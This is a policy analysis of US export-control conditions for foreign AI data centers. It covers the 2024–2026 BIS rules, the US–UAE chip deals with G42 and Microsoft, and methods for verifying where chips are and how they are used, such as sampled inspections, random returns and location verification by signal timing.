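| Binding the states that matter | The United States can restrict China's chips and regulate its own companies. | The United States and China must accept the same limits and checks. | The conditions bind buyers for now. A treaty would have to add the United States and China. |
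| Acceptance by buyers | Buyers want the best chips and have few alternatives. | States will accept intrusive checks if their rivals do too. | Buyers accept checks to get chips now, and could gain a say in the rules later. |
| Trusted findings | Washington needs to convince only itself before it stops a shipment. | Rivals must be able to verify the findings for themselves. | Records and experience can carry over once other states have vetted them. |

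## What the written US rules have asked of foreign data centers

Between October 2024 and March 2026, the US government drew up three sets of terms for foreign data centers that wanted large numbers of American AI chips. BIS published the first two in full. Press reports described the third, which the government withdrew. The government wrote all three for buyers in general rather than negotiating them with one country, so they are a good guide to what a supplier would verify if buyers accepted its conditions without negotiating.

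### Approval in advance

The validated end user program, which is older than the chip controls, lets buyers that BIS has approved in advance receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment. Until October 2024 it served only buyers in China and India, such as Samsung's memory chip factory in Xi'an. BIS then opened it to data centers in any country where AI chips needed a license, except China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

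The rule in the Federal Register (2024) let either the data center or its supplier apply. The application had to list current and likely customers and say how much computing power each use would need. It also had to describe the applicant's security, its ties to governments and armed forces, and its plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of the building. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed it together. They would consider whether to visit the site first and whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the chips, so a company that wanted approval needed that government to talk to Washington.

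BIS would then send the data center a letter setting out its conditions, which could differ with the risk. They might bar staff who worked for blacklisted organizations, or limit the computing power that the data center sold to customers from certain countries. The chips had to stay at approved sites. Twice a year the data center had to report to BIS:

- which chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them
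- how it was using its computing power
- who its customers were and what they used it for

The data center also had to let US officials review its records on site, which might reveal a customer missing from its list. A customer who claimed to be designing drugs while training a language model would be harder to catch, and the rule included no method for detecting this. BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of an approval.

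BIS expected only about ten applications. Its list of approved buyers, published with the rule, had eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, and none was approved as a data center. It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center. Three months after opening the program to data centers, BIS rebuilt it as part of a much larger rule.

### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based.

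Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy almost freely. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. A buyer there had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them out for training the largest models. The supplier had to send that certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. China, the other embargoed countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.

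All other countries fell in between, from the UAE and India to Switzerland. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the favored allies. Each country in the middle group could have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790,000,000 from 2025 through 2027. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, this is the 50,000-chip cap mentioned earlier. BIS would have presumed approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, then refused them. To double its cap, a country's government would have had to assure the US government that it would protect the chips. Every application would have needed a real purchase order, and most licenses would have lasted one year instead of four, making it harder for a company to reserve a share of the cap without using it.

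Under BIS's counting method, a chip that its owner lost, broke or resold no longer counted toward the cap, so an owner could have made room for another chip by reporting a smuggled one as lost.

Small buyers could avoid the cap and the license altogether. The rule let any one owner in an eligible country receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, which in H100s is

26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and tell BIS when it reached the limit. The exporter had to notify BIS of shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. Harbor Compute, the imaginary data center with 1,000 H100s, would have qualified. BIS would have known the chips had gone there, but Harbor would not have had to submit regular inventories or reports on its customers.

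By themselves, 1,700 H100s are too few to train the most advanced models. Running at half their peak speed, they would take almost four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the rule's separate control on AI models began. But the limit applied to each owner, so ten shell companies that BIS failed to connect could have collected 17,000 chips in a year.

### Universal and national approvals

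For buyers who wanted more, BIS split its data center program in two. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries could apply for universal approval, a single authorization that would let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They would have to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

In return they had to limit where they put their computing power. No more than 25 percent of a company's total could be outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000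 in the UAE.

BIS needed to know each company's total to enforce these percentages, so approved companies had to report their chips at each facility twice a year, including those of their parent companies and subsidiaries. An American company's total included chips inside the United States, which is the closest any of the three designs came to monitoring the supplier's own territory. A treaty would need similar figures, but these reports would have gone only to the US government and would have covered only companies that sought universal approval.

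Companies based anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for national approval, but each approval covered only one country. The limit for each approved company was the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising in steps to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

The limits slowed individual companies more than they limited countries. Several companies could hold national approvals in the same country, and their chips did not count toward that country's cap. Three approved Emirati companies could together have had chips equivalent to 960,000 H100s by 2027, nearly 20 times the UAE's basic cap.

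The rule was inconsistent about how much the host government had to promise. One passage made national approval depend on an arrangement between the two governments, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances before granting it. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the approvals of companies operating in the host country.

### Guards, logs and no windows

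The rule gave approved companies several pages of duties, many of them ordinary building security. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to follow the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year.

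Companies also had to document who held the chips in transit, report thefts and losses within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify. They had to install tamper-detection mechanisms. Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they could show that their chips had not left the country. The rule's example was location verification using nearby secure servers.

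A third set of duties mainly targeted China. Companies had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, disclose Chinese investment above a small amount, and keep former employees of the Chinese government or army from entering the data center unescorted.

BIS also barred approved companies from letting their chips support censorship or unlawful surveillance. The companies needed BIS's agreement to train a closed model with 10²⁶ operations or more outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to rent out chips for such training to a company based outside those countries. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. The companies could still run finished models for customers and adjust an existing model with up to 25 percent of the computing power used in its original training.

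The written penalties were severe. A company that broke the terms could lose its approval in one country or everywhere, along with its chip allocations and future licenses. Losing approval worldwide would cost a large cloud company far more than it could earn by diverting chips at one site. In the earlier inequality, where a buyer complies if pV > G, this penalty raised V, the value of future deliveries. Annual security certification raised p, the chance of getting caught, but mostly for breaches an assessor could see.

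### A control on the models themselves

Before the Diffusion Rule, the chip controls had covered hardware and related technology. The rule also required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used the computing power spent on training as a proxy for what a model could do. It reasoned that a thief could copy stolen weights without limit, so a single theft might give a terrorist group permanent use of a dangerous model.

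The control reached models trained abroad. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained such a model on American-designed chips, the model's weights would come under the EAR, much as a chip made in Taiwan with American technology does. By default, BIS would deny licenses to export these weights to countries outside the group of allies. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could still store weights in most other countries if they met the rule's security standards.

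The rule had two large exemptions. Anyone could publish the weights of a model of any size. A closed model needed no license if it was less capable than the best open one, so the control would have covered fewer models each time a stronger open model appeared. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs a hundred times smaller than the rule's threshold, with no exemption for companies that release their models' weights.

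BIS expected the rule to allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced models and largest clusters spread around the world. But the rule dealt with where companies trained and stored models, so an American company could train a model of any size in Texas and sell access to it over the internet.

### How the Diffusion Rule ended

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it and would replace it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

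Industry and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia had argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The European Commission had objected to restrictions on some EU members and their companies. To raise its cap, Poland's government would have had to make promises to Washington about chips, while neighboring Germany had no cap.

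The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left it in the regulations, which caused confusion. The rule had moved a November 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to another part of the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published more than a year after the announcement. Until then, exporters had reason to doubt whether one of the main barriers between Chinese companies and American chips was still in force.

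In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights and several of the license exceptions, in the same document that introduced its remote access controls. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept an exception that lets companies receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States therefore still claims broad legal authority over chips abroad, but it has dropped the detailed terms it drafted for the data centers that use them.

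### The March 2026 draft

The promised replacement seemed close in March 2026, when press reports described a draft rule that tied a buyer's duties to the number of chips, with thresholds near 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000. The terms under discussion included assurances from the buyer's government, site visits, and matching investment in the United States. The government withdrew the draft later that month.

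The draft seems to have been meant for bigger customers than the Diffusion Rule was. Its lowest threshold was below that rule's exemption of about 1,700 H100s, but its upper two were two and four times the rule's basic cap for an entire country. The comparison is rough because newer chips do several times the work of an H100.

Matching investment was new among the three designs and is unrelated to verification, since a buyer could invest in American data centers and still rent its chips to a forbidden customer. A duty to invest would also have given the United States a financial stake in approving large buyers and keeping them approved, which would make it harder for other governments to trust an American report that such a buyer was obeying the rules.

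Since then BIS has published no general set of terms like these. In July 2026 it wrote a rule for the UAE alone.

| | Data center program, October 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Draft of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Keep chips at approved sites. Report inventory, customers and uses twice a year. | Stay within caps. Account for all chips, meet security standards and, outside allied countries, train no closed models of 10²⁶ operations or more. | Terms rising with the number of chips, including government assurances and matching investment. |
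| Checker | US officials, by reviewing records and visiting sites. | US officials, plus an outside assessor who certifies security each year. | Site visits. |
| Penalty | Suspension or loss of approval, and penalties under the EAR. | Loss of approval in one country or worldwide, loss of chip allocations and licenses, and legal penalties. | None took effect, because the government withdrew the draft. |

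### Which duties would help verify an AI agreement

Much of what BIS wrote bears on the search for hidden chips, one of the four checks that Baker and colleagues describe. BIS wanted inventories, advance notice of new sites, location verification and records of disposal because they would help stop smuggling, but they would also help a treaty body learn where chips were.

Protecting model weights from theft would also serve both purposes, because a limit on training is less effective if a state can steal a finished model. The bans on Chinese equipment and the vetting of staff for Chinese ties only protect the United States against a rival, so a treaty that included China could hardly adopt them. The percentage limits on where companies put their chips would keep computing power in America and allied countries, but would not reduce the total or make any of it safer.

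The ban on large training runs is the rule closest to what an AI agreement would contain, but BIS had no good way to enforce it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 56 million hours at half its peak speed. A company using its full national allowance of 320,000 H100s in 2027 could have finished one in about a week, if it could link all the chips together, but its reports to BIS were due only every six months.

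The Diffusion Rule gave BIS its first training limit to enforce, but the regular reports it required would not have revealed a banned run. The October 2024 program had required data centers to describe how they and their customers were using their computing power. The Diffusion Rule cut this description from the regular reports, leaving the inventory, the delivery dates and, for companies with national approval, a list of customers. Applicants still had to say in advance how much computing power they needed for each use. Companies also had to log how customers used their systems and show BIS their records on request, so an official who already suspected a banned run could have asked for the logs.

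## What the United States and the UAE agreed, 2024 to 2025

Anyone could read BIS's general rules and work out what they required of a data center, but the terms for the UAE came out of private negotiations. Much of what the public knows about those terms comes from unnamed sources or from companies that wanted to buy or sell the chips.

The main buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The ruling family, the state investment fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own stakes in G42, according to Malay Mail (2025). If BIS suspected G42 of cheating and asked the Emirati government for help, the officials who got the request might well report to G42's chairman.

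### A contract between two companies

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is a contract between the two of them. Microsoft says they drew it up "in close consultation" with the US and UAE governments.

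The contract was between companies, each of which gave security assurances to its own government. A month after the deal, Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* reported that the two governments had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology.

The companies have not published the contract. Microsoft lists the subjects it covers: cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on customers. Its executives described a few actual terms to reporters:

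- G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, and may not let Chinese firms train AI models with it.
- G42 must follow American regulations as they change.
- If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts.

The contract also reportedly forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries (CSIS).

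This leaves much of the enforcement to Microsoft. The company is well placed to notice a breach, since it runs the cloud software and has a director on G42's board. It has a financial reason not to report one, because it owns part of G42 and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. But if it hid a breach and BIS found out, it could lose its export licenses in the UAE and elsewhere.

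The deal had two phases. In the first, Microsoft would hold back sensitive technology. The second phase could include advanced chips and even model weights, and would need the Commerce Department's approval. Smith called the provisions for that approval "informal" and said it was pretty clear whether Commerce Secretary Raimondo approved of something.

### How far G42 broke with China

American officials wanted G42 to drop its Chinese partners before it received advanced chips. A House committee had found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 told the CSIS researchers that in November 2023 it had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It also scrapped the Chinese hardware in its data centers, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.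 Their account is useful, although Microsoft was about to become, or already was, a shareholder in G42.

The sale of the investments is more doubtful. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The CSIS researchers thought this looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment.

They also asked whether other Emirati companies were following G42's example. A promise by G42 to avoid Huawei would not by itself bind the state-owned telecom company e&, which signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 to work on its networks, including data centers. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE.

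### The first licenses

In late 2024, the US government approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. One source dated the approval to September, when the Emirati president met President Biden in Washington and the two countries agreed to cooperate on AI. Neither Microsoft nor the Commerce Department would comment on the license, so its reported terms come from three unnamed sources in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*.

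Microsoft had to bar several groups from the facility, including personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that face special license requirements. It also had to bar employees of any organization headquartered in China and individuals under US Treasury sanctions. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

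BIS could check most of this with entry records and customer lists. The reported terms did not limit the size of model a permitted customer could train, so BIS would have learned little from them about compliance with the kind of AI treaty other researchers have proposed.

In October 2024 the CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 gave them documents listing some of its duties under US export licenses, such as allowing inspections, keeping records, monitoring computer security and reporting any noncompliance to BIS. G42 had also adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government catalog. The researchers found nothing to contradict G42's account but could not fully verify it. They also doubted that normal commercial security would stop an attack by a state. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the group but did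 not fund the research.

Microsoft later published its chip totals. Its licenses under the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, this time as GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. Microsoft said these licenses came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not describe them.

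By TPP, an H100 counts for slightly more than three A100s. If Microsoft used the same conversion, its combined 81,900 A100s would equal about 26,000 H100s, roughly half the basic cap that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country.

### Five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI. In the four-paragraph summary published on the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, the United States promised to help with a 1-gigawatt data center that would meet "robust US security standards" and be the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. Both governments also promised to make Emirati investment in the United States easier. The summary does not specify a number of chips, a right to inspect, or a penalty for a breach.

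Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that 5 gigawatts could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then. The first gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI and G42 with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

**The chip allowance.** Two sources told Reuters that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. Neither government published the 500,000 figure, which drew the most attention. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story, gave the same annual figure. At that rate, the campus would take five years to fill.

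The sources warned that the draft could change. Some later accounts treated it as settled, including a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026) that said the president had approved 500,000 chips in May 2025. The licenses made public that year covered far fewer chips.

A limit of 500,000 chips would also allow more computing power as each chip became more powerful. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to set limits in computing power instead. BIS had used TPP to set limits this way in the Diffusion Rule.

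The UAE agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The draft that Reuters described was stricter, requiring G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has estimated that a gigawatt of data centers and power supply costs $45 billion, so matching the full five-gigawatt campus would cost about $225 billion. Neither government has announced any right for the UAE to inspect the American data centers it pays for.

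G42 would build the campus. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services from them. Elsewhere, the announcement describes G42 as operating the campus "in partnership with" American companies, which could mean less American control. The computing power was for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

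An American operator would make monitoring much easier, because BIS can question the company's executives in Washington and penalize it under American law without Emirati help. If G42 operated the building, BIS would depend much more on cooperation from G42 and the Emirati government.

### Security terms to follow

The governments announced the campus before they had worked out how to protect it. The draft that Reuters described left the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group. In June, five people briefed on the project said US officials had still not decided on the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement. Two of the five expected a ban on Chinese technology and restrictions on employing Chinese nationals (The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*).

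On May 28, 2025, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote that approved Emirati organizations would keep regulated American technology inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments" (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). He did not name the auditors or say who would see their findings. Oversight by both governments would at least give the UAE a formal part in checking its own companies.

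By October 2025, after the Emiratis agreed to reciprocal investments, Washington had approved chip exports for Oracle and other American companies to use in the UAE, but G42 was still waiting for approval. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports a spokesperson's claim that G42 already had "gold-standard" protections and could safely own the chips. According to Semafor, G42 had little more to offer because its procedures already met industry standards.

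On November 19, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approvals.

The order of 35,000 chips was about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 would have received under the draft. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the order would fill about 7 percent of Stargate UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts the share at about a tenth, or 100 megawatts. G42 had received only a first batch, of unknown size, before BIS stopped requiring licenses for approved Emirati buyers in July 2026.

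G42 added a detail about the conditions in a press release (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*), saying that it would run the chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, which had approval under BIS guidelines. The Commerce Department's short statement did not mention the environment.

### The Common Operating Picture

In February 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious form of monitoring, the Common Operating Picture. It would be a display showing American officials where G42's American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. The name is a military term for a display that gives several commands the same view of a situation.

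G42 plans to verify the chips' locations and to use cryptography to track their work, down to individual tokens. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or produces. A tamper-resistant count of tokens could show how much work the chips had done for each customer, but would not by itself show what the work was for, such as designing drugs or missiles.

Token counts could help verify a limit on training, if G42 also recorded the size of each model. Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run as

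operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (its weights) on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the Diffusion Rule but far above the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. G42's announcement did not mention recording model sizes. Semafor had reported in October 2025 that G42 could already watch for changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a very large model. If the system works as described, it comes closer to checking what chips compute than anything in the reported license terms, though G42 would be the first to see any warning.

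It is unclear how much of the Common Operating Picture exists. The UAE Embassy describes a pilot that already gives US partners "real-time, verifiable visibility" and tracks every token. G42 was more cautious, announcing its "intent to develop" the framework and saying that it "intends to deploy" the cryptographic tracking. In November 2025, three months before it announced this plan, G42 said in a press release that the chip licenses built on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". Given that timing, the phrase may have meant only a shared understanding between the governments.

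The news coverage is inconclusive. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* is based on G42's announcement and on remarks by Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised the plan to Congress. According to Combs, Helberg said only that the system "could allow" American policymakers total transparency. The CSIS visit was more independent, but it was more than a year before the announcement.

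Helberg also called the system voluntary. It would become a supplier condition only if BIS wrote it into a license. Otherwise G42 could stop sharing the data without breaking any rule. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* argues that because the framework belongs to G42, the company can set standards that help it buy more chips rather than standards that keep chips from China.

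### What is public and what is not

| | Published by a government or company | Known only from press reports | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | The investment, the board seat and the subjects covered | Penalties, London arbitration, and limits on Chinese training and surveillance | The contract |
| Microsoft's licenses, 2024 and 2025 | The computing power approved, in A100 equivalents | Who may not enter the facility or train models there (2024) | The licenses, and the "updated" safeguards of 2025 |
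| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | A short summary, the campus plans and the promise of matching investment | The draft allowance of 500,000 chips a year | Any fuller agreement and its security terms |
| G42's approval, November 2025 | The maximum quantity, and the fact that conditions exist | Pressure on the UAE to deliver its promised investments | The conditions, and what BIS has found |
| Common Operating Picture, February 2026 | G42's plans and the embassy's description | Little beyond those accounts | Test results, and which officials can see the data |

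Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published floor plan or list of security measures would help a thief, and G42's customers have trade secrets. But neither reason explains why the public cannot see, for example, how often G42 must report to BIS. BIS published that kind of requirement in its general rules for data centers.

### Congress asks for the terms

Members of both parties complained that they could not judge the safeguards. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the Microsoft deal. Two months later McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the White House. They objected to an "unprecedented transfer" of sensitive technology without congressional consultation or clear rules, and asked for an intelligence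 assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before any of the technology reached G42. They also asked for a briefing on the safeguards before the second phase, which they thought would need much stronger protections than the first (House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024)).

Microsoft replied that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement, and had changed it in response. McCaul and Moolenaar acknowledged "numerous productive conversations" with the company. Both accounts can be true, because the chairmen were mainly asking for the government's own assessment, and conversations with the exporter are a poor substitute for one.

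Objections grew as the deals got larger. In May 2025 eight Democratic senators wrote that the Gulf agreements traded sensitive technology for "illusory promises of foreign investment", and called for guardrails on human rights and on resale to Russia and China (Senate Democrats (2025)). Administration officials responded mostly in posts on X, which The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* collected. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion. Lutnick added that the United States would authorize only data centers with operators it had approved, such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

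Lutnick gave the better answer because he named a check that outsiders could at least partly observe. Sacks was relying on a security agreement whose conditions officials had still not settled in June, according to the Reuters sources. That month the House committee on China sent Lutnick its own list of conditions, including bans on Chinese equipment and on physical or remote access by Chinese entities.

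By 2026 some Democrats were also questioning the motives behind the approvals. Days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to find out whether the stake had influenced the chip licenses and whether BIS had followed its normal review process. Under Secretary Kessler, who heads BIS, later testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family.

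The letters do not show that the investment changed any decision, but a government deciding whether to believe an American report on G42 would be foolish to ignore it. Even if the inspectors are honest, a financial tie between the president's family and G42's chairman gives Beijing a reason to raise its estimate of q, the chance that Washington would report a cheating site as clean.

In August 2026, fifteen months after the framework, two House Democrats, including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026)). If Meeks has to ask what the UAE promised, officials in Beijing or Brussels have little hope of checking whether it complied.

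## Whether the United States can see a breach

Even with the full text of every agreement, Congress could not tell whether the UAE was keeping its promises unless American officials could detect a breach. A buyer tempted to cheat would consider how likely those officials were to notice, which is p in the earlier inequality, pV > G. Advocates of supplier conditions assume that p is high.

Avellar and Grunewald rate their ten checks by how reliably each would catch a cheater. A high rating means even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would find the check hard to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated cheater could evade it, and a low rating means a moderately well-funded cheater could evade it.

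| Question | Check | Effectiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Tracing a sample through shipping documents | Low | In similar forms |
| | On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| | Video from fixed cameras | Medium | In similar forms |
| | Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | In similar forms |
| | Random requests to return chips | High | No |
| | Location verification by signal delay | High | No |
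| Who has them? | Deeper checks on customers | Medium | Yes |
| | Audits of those customer checks | Medium | In similar forms |
| What are they used for? | Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | In similar forms |
| | Audits of cloud capacity | Medium | No |

The ratings are the researchers' judgment and do not come from tests. Checks on how chips are used are the weakest, although an AI agreement would depend on them most.

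### Counting the chips

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends in its export license, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list and make sure that the machines work. Suppose a data center should have 35,000 chips, the most that the Commerce Department let G42 buy in November 2025, and 1 percent of them are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips picked at random from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is

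1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A sample of the same size would work almost as well at a site ten times as large, because the chance of detecting missing chips depends mainly on the share that are missing. A small team could therefore check even a very large campus, provided that nobody can fake the check.

A 2026 indictment alleges that three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and deceived inspectors. One of them pleaded guilty in October, while Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

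If deception leaves inspectors only a 20 percent chance of noticing each missing chip they look for, the chance that the sample of 300 reveals the gap falls from 95 percent to about 45 percent (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). Even that is optimistic because it assumes each check is independent. A deception that works on one rack will probably work on the next, in which case a larger sample hardly helps. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff who meet them and cryptographically verify the identity of a sample of running chips. The cryptographic check takes longer than reading a serial number but is harder to fake.

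A sample large enough for export enforcement may be too small for a treaty as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If 17 of the 35,000 chips went missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 14 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to check roughly 5,700 chips to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips in a building. BIS has records of the chips it has licensed and the shipments exporters have reported, but these do not show which chips are there today. Its general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, although the October 2024 data center program did.

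If inspectors don't notice that 350 chips are missing, satellites are unlikely to find them later. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would draw about 100 megawatts, so 350 would draw about 1 megawatt. Satellites can reliably spot only sites that draw at least 10 megawatts. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images missed all four data centers below that level.

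### Video checks and random returns

Video lets inspectors check a site without traveling to it. The company can install fixed cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, or its staff can carry a camera around the building while an auditor tells them where to go and which racks to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods below a visit because video is easier to stage, and suggest using video to follow up on earlier inspections.

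In a random return, BIS would name particular chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Chips that arrive by such a short deadline were probably already in the country. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a substitute, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

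They expect little disruption, since data centers already replace failed chips. In a study they cite, a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year, so returning 300 would nearly triple the number its staff had to remove. Returning 30 would be much easier but would expose a 1 percent gap only about a quarter of the time.

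### Timing a signal

With location verification, nobody has to visit or remove anything. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip replies using a cryptographic key that only it has, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, a chip that answers within t milliseconds can be no farther away than

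200 × t / 2 kilometers

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 kilometers of it. If the server is in Abu Dhabi, the chip can't be in China, whose nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometers away, but it could be in Riyadh or Doha. A slow answer proves much less, because a poor connection also causes delay.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To place a chip within 20 miles using response time alone, a server would need a reply within about a third of a millisecond. Even that check could miss a chip moved to another company's building across town.

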